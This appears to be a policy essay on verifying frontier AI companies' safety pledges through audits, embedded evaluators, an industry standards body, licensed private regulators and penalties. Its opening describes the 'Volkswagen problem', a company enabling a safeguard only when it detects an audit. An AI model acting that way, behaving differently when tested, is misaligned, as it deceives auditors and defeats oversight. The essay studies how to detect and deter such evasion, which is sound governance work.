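Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call the difficulty of detecting deception the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions when it detected a test. An AI company could likewise switch on a safeguard only during an audit. An honest result can also go out of date, so AVERI and its co-authors want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, for instance after a major change to the system.

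Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry. That may be difficult in such a small field. One contributor to Ziosi and colleagues' report on SB 53 has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California office that receives companies' risk summaries.

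An audit report should also state what the auditors were allowed to see. Staufer and colleagues found that this is rare. The average score for disclosing the evaluators' access and resources was 0.35 out of 2.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year can miss a lot. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing "employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors banking regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff.

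Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for its competitors. According to Amodei, a White House accord has since recommended similar steps across the industry.

Embedded evaluators would be especially useful for monitoring pledges, because they could watch the work as it happens. They could have recorded when Anthropic determined that Mythos Preview needed a risk update, and would have had a good chance of noticing that the biological weapons filters were off for contractors' chats.

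But evaluators who spend months alongside a company's staff may start to see problems as the staff do. A company that can end the arrangement also has some power over what the evaluators report. Anthropic's proposal on embedded evaluators, due on 15 December, will need to address both risks.

Anthropic's policy framework partly addresses the independence of evaluators in general. It would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from shopping around for the most lenient evaluator. If companies can't choose their reviewers, audits and embedded evaluators are probably the best way to check pledges that leave no public trace.

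Discovering that a lab has broken a pledge doesn't make the lab keep it, however. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, made a similar point about outside testing in an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). She said testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, including measurement standards and a duty to fix defects, and that evaluations could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise".

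### An industry standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could write some of those standards. Rubio-Licht traces the talks to a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led organisation similar to FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

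The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they then decided to proceed alone and hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against such a body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

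The AI safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up would clarify how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made, according to 李's Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It would also accredit auditors and set rules for reporting incidents.

Such a body could require every member to keep the same kind of register and report on open pledges in each system card. This would help because the first company to publish its failures looks worse than competitors that publish nothing, a problem no company can solve alone.

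However, the planners have not said how the body would enforce its rules. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and a federal regulator oversees it. An AI body without such powers or oversight would let the industry grade itself, which is only a modest improvement on letting each company grade itself. The first round of assessments would probably exclude Meta and many developers of open models.

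### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark proposed a system in which government sets the goals and government-licensed private regulators compete to find the best methods. AI companies would have to buy oversight from these regulators. Clark works at Anthropic, so the idea has some support inside the industry. In a later article, *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman stress that private governance can't replace what only government can do.

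The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House from different parties introduced in 2026, would create something similar. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that it would treat developers differently according to their size:

- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in development spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework. An outside auditor would certify that the company followed it.
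- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in development spending over the same period, would also need a licensed verifier. The verifier would see its full operations and judge every six months whether its framework and safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI backs the bill. The licensed verifier matters more for pledges than the auditor does, because the verifier could object that a framework has no process for following up on promised research.

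The bill lets each developer choose its verifier. King expects verifiers to compete on quality, because the government could withdraw the licence of one that did biased or shoddy work. But a developer might prefer a lenient verifier to a good one, so the assignment system Anthropic suggests for evaluators would be useful here too.

Neither the auditor nor the verifier would necessarily examine a research plan in a system card. A company could change that by stating in its framework that it keeps a register of its pledges and reports on every open one in its next card. SB 53 would then require it to keep the register, but not to carry out any particular study.

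Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, doubts that governments should define detailed standards. As Model Republic summarises the argument, AI is changing too fast for policymakers to know which standards are best, so SB 53's lack of detailed standards may be a strength. Ball prefers voluntary certification by licensed private bodies. Developers that met these bodies' standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, according to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a summary on LessWrong.

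Ball is probably right about technical tests, which can go out of date as quickly as OpenAI's first test for emotional reliance did. But his objection hardly applies to a register, which doesn't require any particular test. A duty to report what happened to earlier pledges would have made as much sense for GPT-4o as it does for Astra. Ball's certifiers could make keeping the register up to date a condition of legal protection.

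Model Republic agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards but argues that AI companies shouldn't either. It points to accounting, where an independent non-profit board writes the rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board.

The proposals would reveal different things about the rewritten GPT-4o pledge:

| Proposal | Who supports it | What it could check |
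|---|---|---|
| Audits | AVERI | Whether the published results match the data, and whether OpenAI left any out |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic; the White House accord recommends similar steps | Whether anyone was working on the trial before the deadline |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Whether the pledge has a date and a test, if the body adopts such a rule |
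| Licensed private regulators | Hadfield and Clark; OpenAI backs a similar system in the FRONTIER Act | Whether OpenAI has an adequate process for following up on its pledges |

### Making failure cost something

Penalties are the hardest part to design. A severe penalty can distort staff's judgement, as Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's old policy suggests, and it gives companies a reason to promise less.

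A company that pledges a study should be penalized for failing to report on it or for reporting falsely, not for leaving it unfinished. Research often runs late, and fining a company for that would encourage rushed work and pledges that are easy to keep. But a company can always write an honest entry in a register, even when the study is late. A fine of the size SB 53 allows might be enough, because complying would cost almost nothing.

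Safeguard pledges should face stricter rules when a company has used them to justify a release. A company that launches a model with a known weakness and promises a fix could be required either to deliver the fix before releasing its next comparable model or to convince an outside reviewer that the weakness no longer matters. A delayed launch could cost a leading company far more than a $1 million fine, so the rule would be hard to ignore.

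The rule could also delay a safer model over a trivial pledge, so it should apply only to pledges that the company and its reviewer marked as important at the original release. No current proposal includes such a rule. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but few broken pledges would come close to that threshold.
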